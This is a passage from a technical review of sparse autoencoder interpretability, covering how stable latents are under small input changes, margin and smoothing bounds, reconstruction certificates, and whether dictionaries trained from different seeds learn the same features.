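The code could change because the SAE is unstable or because the model's own activation changed. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict one concept from the activation, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original sentences. After the adversarial changes, their error rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 1.5 points on Gemma 2 9B. The activation therefore still represented the main topic. But a probe's output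 depends on only one direction of the activation vector, and the vector can change a lot in the other directions without affecting that output. The probes therefore cannot show how much of the change in the code came from the SAE.

### Margins instead of curvature

Gradient maps are unstable where the gradient turns quickly, which is why lowering curvature helps. An SAE encoder has no curvature to lower. For latent i, it computes

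aᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

where h is the model's activation, wᵢ is the latent's encoder row and bᵢ is its bias. The latent is active if aᵢ is above a threshold θᵢ, which is 0 for ReLU. The value aᵢ is linear in h, so its second derivatives are zero, and a Hessian penalty on it would do nothing. What matters is how close aᵢ is to the threshold.

If the activation changes by δ, then aᵢ changes by wᵢ·δ, which is at most ‖wᵢ‖·‖δ‖ in size. The latent can therefore switch on or off only if

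|aᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖δ‖

The left-hand side is the latent's margin. Suppose the row has length 1 and the threshold is 1. If aᵢ is 3.0, the margin is 2.0, and no change in the activation shorter than 2.0 can switch the latent off. If aᵢ is 1.1, a change of 0.1 is enough.

This helps explain how a synonym can replace a third of the list without switching any of the latents that Li and colleagues followed. The most active latents tend to have the largest margins, and the least active ones are far below their thresholds or never activate. The test of individual latents therefore left out latents near their thresholds, which are the most likely to switch.

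The limit is a worst case, reached when δ points along the encoder row. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, such as those of Llama 3 8B, a change in a random direction typically moves aᵢ by only 1/64 of the limit, or about 1.6%. In a large dictionary, however, some latents will move more than this. If 131,072 encoder rows of equal length pointed in random directions, the most affected latent would move by about 7% of the limit.

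How much the reconstruction changes when a latent switches on or off depends on the activation function. With ReLU, a latent fades to zero as it approaches the threshold, so it contributes almost nothing just before it switches off. With JumpReLU, a latent with a threshold of 2 can drop from 2.01 to 0. An overlap score counts both as one lost latent, although only the JumpReLU latent noticeably changes the reconstruction.

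In a TopK SAE, latents compete with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. An inactive latent j can overtake an active latent i only if

aᵢ − aⱼ ≤ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖δ‖

The list of active latents cannot change if this inequality fails for every pair of an active and an inactive latent. If all the rows have length 1, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most 2, so the list stays the same whenever the k-th largest value exceeds the next largest by more than 2‖δ‖. With more than 100,000 latents, that gap is likely to be small.

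Guarantees for classifiers also divide a margin by a sensitivity. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, divides the winning class's lead by the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. The tutorial distinguishes being certifiable from being robust. A linear classifier is easy to certify because an input's distance to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but it isn't robust if that distance is small. Each ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a linear classifier of this kind, so anyone with the weights can compute exactly how large a change in h it withstands, though that change may be very small.

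The code's sparsity does not improve this distance. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives similar certificates for classifiers that first compress an image with sparse principal component analysis. That method uses sparse weights, so each feature depends on few pixels, and an attacker who can change every pixel slightly has less influence on it. An SAE has few active latents, but each one may depend on every entry of the activation.

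### The encoder gap in sparse coding

Sparse coding, an older method related to the SAE, has a stability theorem based on margins. Instead of using an encoder matrix, it finds the code z for each input x by minimizing

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are dictionary directions of length 1, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. At the solution, the inner product of a direction with the residual x − Dz is λ or −λ if the direction is active, and between the two if it is inactive. An inactive direction's margin is therefore λ minus the absolute value of this inner product.

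Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, build their analysis on the encoder gap τₛ, a measure from earlier work. It is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these margins over the whole dictionary, so all but s directions have a margin of at least τₛ. They prove that if the input changes by at most ν in length and τₛ is above 2ν, then

‖z(x + v) − z(x)‖ ≤ ν / √(1 − ηₛ)

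Here v is the change in the input, and ηₛ measures how far any s directions are from perpendicular. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular and reaches 1 if some of them can cancel completely.

In the proof, a large gap keeps all but s directions inactive both before and after the change, and the reconstruction Dz moves by at most ν. Two codes that use only the same s directions can then be far apart only if some of those directions nearly cancel, which a small ηₛ rules out. The theorem limits how far the code moves, but those s directions may still switch on or off.

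For a classifier that reads the code, Sulam and colleagues obtain a guarantee on the predicted label. It cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min(τₛ/2, ρ·√(1 − ηₛ)/c)

where ρ is the winning class's lead and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. On 200 test images of MNIST digits, this gave certified accuracy comparable to that of randomized smoothing without any noisy copies. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the certified distances, which can never exceed λ/2, but it also made the codes less expressive.

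Three assumptions fail for an SAE on a language model. An SAE multiplies h by a matrix once and applies a threshold instead of solving the minimization. The inner products with the residual therefore need not stay within λ, and the encoder gap no longer determines which latents are active.

The theorem also requires small groups of dictionary directions to be nearly perpendicular. Sulam and colleagues' MNIST dictionary had 256 directions for images of 784 pixels, so all of them could be perpendicular. An SAE's 131,072 directions can't all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. If just two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.9, ηₛ is at least 0.9 and the limit on the code is more than three times as loose. The theorem gives no limit if two directions are identical.

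Finally, the theorem requires a limit on how far the encoder's input moves. For an SAE, that input is h, and no simple formula limits how far h moves when one word changes. Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, unlike the other common layers, have no Lipschitz constant.

This last problem is partly avoidable for text because the number of possible edits is finite. A 20-word sentence with 10 synonyms for each word has 200 one-word variants, and running the model on all of them would show exactly which latents can switch under those substitutions. Replacing two words gives 19,000 variants, so this check is practical only for very small edits.

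### Averaging latents over noise

The counterpart of SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to h, computes the code for many noisy copies and averages the results. With a fixed threshold, a latent's average on/off status has an exact formula. Noise with standard deviation σ in every entry of h changes aᵢ by a normal variable with standard deviation σ‖wᵢ‖, so the share of noisy copies in which the latent is active is

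pᵢ = Φ((aᵢ − θᵢ) / (σ‖wᵢ‖))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This share is above one half exactly when the latent was active without noise. A majority vote over noisy copies therefore returns the original list.

The average is still useful as a measure of confidence, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses it this way for saliency maps. It marks a pixel as important or unimportant only if the share of noisy copies that agree is above a limit τ, and otherwise gives no answer. Each mark is guaranteed to hold for any change to the image of length up to σ·Φ⁻¹(τ). Applied to a latent, this rule gives no answer whenever the margin divided by ‖wᵢ‖ is below that length. The switching inequality gives the same condition without sampling. Sampling could still help for TopK, because a latent's status there also depends on all its competitors.

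Averaging does change the strength of a JumpReLU latent. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the noise in aᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.5. When aᵢ falls from 2.01 to 1.99, the latent's strength drops from 2.01 to 0, but its average strength only falls from 1.22 to 1.18. Averaging reduces faithfulness here much as SmoothGrad does on the maximum, since the averaged code gives a strength of 1.18 to a latent that was inactive in the code the SAE computed. A ReLU latent gains little from averaging, because its strength never changes by more than ‖wᵢ‖·‖δ‖ even without noise, and averaging doesn't lower that limit. The general bound for Gaussian smoothing matters only where the original function jumps or its slope changes abruptly.

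The size of the dictionary causes a larger problem. Suppose 131,072 inactive latents each lie three noise standard deviations below their thresholds. Each has only a 0.135% chance of switching on in a given noisy copy, but there are so many that about 177 switch on per copy on average. The next table shows how strongly this number depends on the margin.

| Distance below the threshold, in noise standard deviations | Latents switched on per noisy copy |
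|---|---|
| 2 | 2,982 |
| 3 | 177 |
| 4 | 4 |

An SAE that normally has 64 active latents would thus have about 240 in each noisy copy, most of them spurious. When the copies are averaged, all 131,072 latents have a strength above zero, so the code is no longer sparse. A TopK SAE always keeps exactly k latents, but spurious ones would replace real ones.

The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of σ per entry has a typical length of 64σ, while a guarantee that requires 98% agreement covers changes of up to about 2σ. The SAE would have to encode activations about 30 times farther from the original than those the guarantee covers, and it was not trained on such activations. Classifiers have the same problem. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), certified accuracy drops sharply when the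 underlying classifier has been trained only on clean images.

Adding the noise earlier might avoid some of this. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends randomized smoothing from class labels to the feature vectors that an encoder produces. For a language model, the noise could consist of synonyms or paraphrases, so h would change only in ways that real text can change it. The averages would contain information that the encoder's margins do not, but each variant would require its own run of the model. No published experiment appears to have tested noise averaging of SAE latents in either form.

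### Constraining encoder norms and margins

The switching inequality suggests shortening the encoder rows or widening the margins. Shortening the rows alone may not help. Dividing wᵢ, bᵢ and θᵢ by 10 and multiplying the latent's dictionary direction by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The row and the margin both shrink by a factor of ten, so the latent switches at exactly the same activations as before. A constraint on the row norm is therefore meaningful only if the scale is fixed, for example by requiring every dictionary direction to have length 1.

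With the scale fixed, shortening the rows has a drawback. Let dᵢ be the latent's dictionary direction. For the latent's activation to have the right strength when h contains dᵢ, the product wᵢ·dᵢ has to be about 1, so the row's length must be at least 1. A row of exactly that length must equal dᵢ, which makes the latent also respond to every other feature whose direction overlaps with dᵢ.

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The row (1, 0) gives 1 for the first feature, but it also gives 0.6 when only the second is present. The row (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, but its length is 1.25, so a change of a given size in the activation h can move its value 25% further. In general, to give 1 for one feature and 0 for another with cosine similarity c, a row needs a length of 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 for a similarity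 of 0.9. Shorter rows are less sensitive to changes in h but more exposed to interference from other features.

The usual method for building Lipschitz networks, which keeps each weight matrix from lengthening any vector, would be far too strict. In an encoder with 32 times as many rows as dimensions, the rows' typical length could be at most 0.18, but a row needs length 1 for its latent's activation to match the feature's strength.

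Moving the threshold cannot widen all the margins either. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the margin of an inactive latent at 0.5 from 0.5 to 1.5, but reduces the margin of an active latent at 2.5 from 1.5 to 0.5. A training penalty could instead push the values aᵢ away from the threshold. This suits features that are clearly present or absent. A feature that comes in degrees, such as how formal a text is, would lose its weak values, and the reconstruction would be less accurate. Raising λ has a similar effect in sparse coding, where it widens the encoder gap and makes the codes coarser.

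These drawbacks follow from the encoder's formula, but none of the SAE studies discussed here measures them. Li and colleagues point out that standard SAEs and related methods have no structural constraints or training objectives aimed at robustness.

### Training on noisy or adversarial inputs

A developer could also add noise to h during training and have the SAE reconstruct the clean activation. As long as no latent switches, the noise only adds a random error to each active latent. If the dictionary directions of the active latents are nearly perpendicular, the average squared reconstruction error rises by about

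σ² · Σ ‖wᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the active latents. Noise therefore works as a penalty on the length of the encoder rows. It also penalizes latents that lie close enough to their thresholds for the noise to switch them. This is simpler than constraining norms or margins by hand, because training balances both penalties against reconstruction fidelity automatically. But ordinary Gaussian noise treats all directions alike, while a synonym may move h along a few directions to which particular latents are very sensitive.

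The nearest experiment concerns diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over many steps instead of producing one word after another. Their activations depend on how much of the text is still masked. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on activations from two such models, Dream and LLaDA, sampled equally from all levels of masking. Feature activations then varied by less than 15% between levels. Showing that the mixed training helped would require a comparison with an SAE trained at a single level. The figure also doesn't measure whether the same features stay active when one word changes. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes masking as a regularizer to make SAEs more robust.

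Adversarial training would replace the random noise with the worst change within a set length. If an attacker can change h directly, the worst change for a single latent is already known, because it points along the encoder row. Attacks on text take much more compute. SAE training normally uses precomputed activations in bulk, and the SAEs in *Steering Without Breaking* were each trained on at least 160 million. Adversarial training on text would have to search for a harmful word and rerun the language model for each candidate. Pairing each sentence with one paraphrase and penalizing differences between the two codes would take less compute, although it would not find the worst case.

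Any penalty of this kind conflicts with accurate reconstruction. If two activations lie a distance D apart and the SAE gives both the same code, they get the same reconstruction. The average squared error is smallest when that reconstruction is the midpoint between them, where it equals D²/4. If the same latents stay active but their strengths can differ, the error can be smaller because the strengths still encode part of the difference. A penalty on changes in which latents are active therefore harms fidelity less than a penalty on every change in the code. There appears to be no published experiment that trained an SAE on adversarial inputs and measured the stability of its activations.

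### Scoring latents by their effect on the output

Smoothing and Integrated Gradients do apply directly to another use of SAEs, which is scoring latents by their effect on an output, such as the probability of a particular next word. Researchers compute these scores because an active latent may have little influence on what the model does next. Let F(z) be that output when the model's remaining layers run on the reconstruction from code z. These layers are deep and nonlinear, so the gradient of F can change quickly with z, just as an image classifier's gradient can with the pixels.

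IG takes the code as input instead of the image and uses an all-zero code as the baseline. Inactive latents then score zero, and the scores sum to F(z) − F(0). F(z) is not quite the original model's output, because the reconstruction ĥ differs from h. IG can treat the difference h − ĥ as another input with its own score.

SmoothGrad needs more care because adding noise with standard deviation σ to all 131,072 entries of the code would shift the reconstruction by about 362σ if the dictionary directions have length 1. Limiting the noise to 64 active latents reduces the shift to about 8σ, but the average then covers only codes with the same active latents. Either method can steady the scores of latents already on the list, but replacing a word with a synonym can still change the list, because the encoder determines it before any of these gradients are computed.

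### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, give a certificate that concerns what the model predicts when it runs on SAE reconstructions. (Such a replacement can also change the model's own resistance to attack, as Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found for prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, but that is a separate question from whether the latents are stable.)

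The method first collects every latent that appears among the 64 most active on a set of calibration texts. It then runs the model on new texts with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, using only latents from this pool. The average loss of the original model, R(M), satisfies

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δ·η

R(proxy) is the average loss with the reconstruction, and ε is the average difference in loss between the original model and the version with the unrestricted SAE. η is how often a new text needs a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Smoothing the probabilities slightly keeps Δ finite. All three terms are estimated from held-out text, with a margin added for the limited sample.

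Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter limit. Going through the SAE is useful as a diagnostic, because the limit is low only if the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, that loss is 16.97 bits per token, and the model's own loss is 5.29. The table shows the results for SAEs at six layers, and its last column gives the value that the certificate approaches as the sample grows.

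| Layer | Loss with the reconstruction | Average difference in loss | Same most likely next token | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

At layer 16 and earlier, no amount of data would make the certificate informative. The later SAEs reconstruct the activation better, and fewer layers follow them to magnify their errors. GPT-2 Small, a much older model, showed little difference between layers, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

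Part of the failure at the early layers may come from the number of latents kept in the test. The Llama SAEs normally keep 192, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 so that they could compare models. At layer 30, a stricter version of the certificate needed about 774,000 samples to become informative with 16 latents, but only about 1,000 with 128.

The test is also easy to pass. The SAE at layer 20 passes comfortably, although the model's most likely next token stays the same only 36% of the time. The difference in loss and the rate of agreement are better measures of an SAE's faithfulness than whether the certificate is informative.

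One experiment comes close to a stability test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the pool from clean text but replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones. The certificates for all three models they tested remained informative, but not when all the tokens were random. The experiment measures whether the SAE still supports the model's predictions on damaged text, not whether the same latents stay active. An SAE could replace a third of its active latents after every synonym and still receive a good certificate, as long as the new combination reconstructs the activation equally well.

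Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of individual latents from the certificate. They did check that the identity of the latents matters. When they randomly reassigned the strengths to other dictionary directions, the difference in loss grew substantially in all three models. But they point out that the same would happen with a dictionary no one can interpret, because any learned encoder depends on its own decoder.

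## What makes two trainings of a dictionary find the same features, and at what cost?

The synonym tests in the previous section changed the input to a single trained SAE. Retraining can change the dictionary. An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds often learn different directions. A latent that responds to legal citations in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other. Seed stability is the extent to which the two dictionaries agree, and it could be low even if each SAE has perfect activation stability.

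### Matching two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to work out which latents in two dictionaries correspond. They compute the cosine similarity between each direction in one dictionary and each direction in the other.

The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, but several latents can then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity:

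S(D, D′) = max over π of (1/m) · Σᵢ dᵢ · d′_π(i)

Here m is the number of latents and π runs over all possible pairings. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0° and 20° in a plane, and the other has directions at 10° and 90°. Both directions in the first dictionary are nearest to the one at 10°, so the nearest-neighbor average is 0.98. A one-to-one pairing must also use the direction at 90°, which lowers the best average to 0.66.

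Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A latent counted as shared if Hungarian matching paired it with the same partner on encoder rows and on dictionary directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

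The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15, but it still allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. The exact threshold matters less because the best match for most latents was either close or nearly unrelated. Nearest-neighbor matching also gave almost the same share of latents above the threshold as the Hungarian algorithm.

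When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with an accuracy of 0.865. The latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would recognize as meaningful.

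### Which features reappear?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

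Unstable features activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. Among features with reliable automatically written descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

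Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off random groups of either stable or unstable latents. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents rarely activate. Removing the stable latents still lowered explained variance and harmed next-word prediction much more.

Comparing features across seeds also revealed a problem that was not visible in the scores for automatic descriptions. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, can still get high description scores, but few of their features reappeared across seeds.

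### Why a subspace can return when its directions do not

A set of directions spans a subspace, which consists of everything that combinations of those directions can reach. Different sets can span the same subspace. For example, one dictionary might contain

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each set has three perpendicular unit directions, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared. An SAE combines its directions with positive strengths only, so the two sets would not reconstruct every activation equally well. But if the activations vary little in this space, the difference in training loss may be too small to favor one set.

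Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such ambiguity in the real dictionaries. The leading directions of variation among one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions really uses) was 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for stable features.

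To test whether this could cause instability, they generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The SAEs also found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The experiment shows that shared low-dimensional structure can make features unstable, but GPT-2 is a much less extreme case. Its roughly 1,600 unstable features occupy some 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, or three to four features per dimension, compared with ten in the artificial plane. Part of the difference in effective rank may also come from the smaller number of unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

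### The trade with explained variance

The type of SAE and the number of active latents affect seed stability. The table shows the same study's results for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every SAE. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
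| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable, likely because the SAE then has more ways to build nearly the same reconstruction. At around 60 active latents, ReLU SAEs are far more stable than TopK ones but explain less of the variance.

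Greater stability can also mean less sparsity. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents per token explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and is much more stable. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

Studies disagree on which types of SAE are more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than ReLU, but a 2025 study by Song and colleagues found the opposite in its settings. Different numbers of dead latents, which never activate, may explain part of the disagreement.

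Changing the training loss can also make dictionaries more stable. The usual squared error gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, so the data do little to determine the features there. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the squared error with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. With α = 0 this is the usual loss, and raising α toward 1 gives more weight to the low-variance directions. Higher values could reduce instability but lowered explained variance substantially.

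Pooling features from several runs largely avoided this tradeoff. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had few unstable features. The average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but two scores for removing or isolating a chosen concept fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

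Most of the added compute goes to training several SAEs instead of one. The brief training also made some of the chosen features less likely to reappear in other runs, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Even if a dictionary's features are common in ordinary SAEs, a second pool built from different runs might not reproduce that dictionary.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

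A regularizer can improve seed stability by ruling out some of the dictionaries that fit the data about equally well. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, do this by requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of data points:

D = WA

Each row of A is an activation vector from the data, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1. With two data points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, every dictionary entry must lie on the line segment between them, whereas an ordinary SAE could place an entry anywhere.

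Using every activation would be impractical, so the method replaces A with a smaller set of points C. These are the centers of clusters that k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, finds in the data. A relaxed version adds a correction of limited length to each direction:

D = WC + Λ, with ‖Λᵢ‖ ≤ δ

A larger δ allows better reconstruction but ties the directions less closely to the data.

Fel and colleagues measured an average matched similarity of about 0.5 across runs of ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts surviving a change of seed, but it could also mean that every concept changed partly. They report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as older dictionary methods, and that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as the best SAEs.

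### Does the stability come from the starting point?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the comparison between archetypal and ordinary SAEs was unfair. In the public implementation, every archetypal run uses the same cluster centers and starts with W equal to the identity matrix, so the two dictionaries are identical before training. Ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. The archetypal dictionaries' agreement after training may mean only that they stayed close to their common start. Runs from different starting points would have to converge to show that the data determine the features.

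They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means initialization without the archetypal constraint. The next table shows the average similarity under Hungarian matching and the explained variance. The image activations came from running DINOv2 on photographs from a single class, rabbits, and the text activations came from one layer of Pythia 160M.

| Training | Similarity, images | Explained variance, images | Similarity, text | Explained variance, text |
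|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

In both settings, the dictionaries were most similar when the trainings shared a start and had no constraint. Adding the constraint made them less similar and lowered explained variance, especially on text. Gerasimov and colleagues also could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

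In a longer experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung also trained pairs of archetypal SAEs from different random starts. Their dictionaries converged, but more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from each direction to its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and to 0.17 for ordinary ones.

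They also object to the use of cosine similarity, which depends on the angle from the origin and can mislead when all the activations lie far to one side. The points (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, but after subtracting their mean, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions and the similarity is −1. Among the k-means centers, the average similarity was 0.36 for text and 0.30 for images before centering, and almost zero afterward. Fel and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code. The results in the table use centered activations.

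The experiments are strong evidence that the shared start, rather than the constraint, produced the agreement in these two cases, but they do not show that the constraint never helps. They cover only one image class and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings, and longer training could change the ranking of the methods. The random starts may also have put archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage, because if the random weights in W are spread over many cluster centers, every dictionary entry starts close to the average of the data and has far to move. Brzozowski and Chung also have a competing method.

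A shared start can still help a team reproduce its own dictionary, but publishing an ordinary SAE's random seed and training-data order would do much the same. The evidence for the archetypal approach would be stronger if k-means were rerun on separate samples of data and the resulting dictionaries still agreed, because the common starting point would then come from the data. Brzozowski and Chung kept the cluster centers fixed in all their experiments.

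A similar problem may affect other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect this helped an earlier study match features between neighboring layers.

### Fixing the product of encoder row and dictionary direction

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes the competing method, which requires the product of each latent's encoder row and dictionary direction, wᵢ·dᵢ, to equal 1. A latent needs a product of about 1 to activate at the right strength, but ordinary training does not enforce this. In the SAEs Brzozowski and Chung examined, many latents had a product near 1, but a substantial group had one near zero. Latents with higher products were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to describe automatically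 (0.32).

Aligned training builds the constraint into the encoder. For each latent, it learns an unrestricted vector aᵢ and computes the encoder row as

wᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ·dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²) · dᵢ

For example, let dᵢ be (0.6, 0.8) and aᵢ be (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.2, so the formula adds 0.8 times dᵢ to aᵢ. This gives wᵢ = (1.48, 0.14), whose dot product with dᵢ is exactly 1. The method needs no extra loss term and has no settings to tune.

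Weight tying, an older and stricter method, makes the encoder row equal to the dictionary direction, so the encoder cannot cancel interference. Aligned training lets the encoder use the part of the row perpendicular to the dictionary direction to cancel it. In the experiments, both methods reduced the number of dead latents, but weight tying harmed reconstruction while aligned training improved it.

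On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed better than standard ones at all three dictionary sizes and all four sparsity levels tested. With 4,096 latents, about 20% were dead under standard training and almost none under aligned training. For TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma, aligned training made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot the gains in stability and reconstruction without giving values, so the gains are hard to compare with the results of other methods.

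It is also unclear why the method makes dictionaries more stable. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that it removes a freedom to rotate the encoder relative to the dictionary. But the constraint fixes only one number per latent, while a Gemma encoder row has 2,304 entries. It also places no limit on the dictionary directions, so any dictionary that standard training can find is still possible.

Fewer dead latents may account for some of the gain. A dead latent's direction depends mostly on its random initialization, so it has no real counterpart in another run. If live latents have an average similarity of 0.80, dead ones average 0.15, and 20% of latents are dead, the overall average is 0.67. Reviving all the dead latents could raise it to 0.80 without making any other feature more stable. Reporting the similarity of live latents separately would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer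 dead ones.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability in a single TopK SAE. They measured six properties of each latent and checked them against SAEs trained with two other seeds. The study used Pythia 70M and SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active at a time. It left out latents that reappeared in only one of the other two dictionaries, which makes the remaining ones easier to classify.

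The best single predictor of stability was neighbor crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one has the more crowded neighborhood 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Activation frequency alone ranks such pairs correctly 61% of the time, and a classifier using all six properties does so 87% of the time.

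Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more room for runs to differ. They favor the explanation that crowded regions represent important concepts, to which every run devotes many latents.

Crowding could also have created false matches, because a latent in a crowded region has many directions close to it. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents activated. The typical correlation was 0.90 between a stable latent and its match, but at most 0.03 between that latent and the next-closest candidate. Agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there appear to be real.

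This finding is consistent with the low-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2, because directions confined to 450 dimensions can still lie far from one another. It suggests that confinement to a subspace and crowding affect stability differently.

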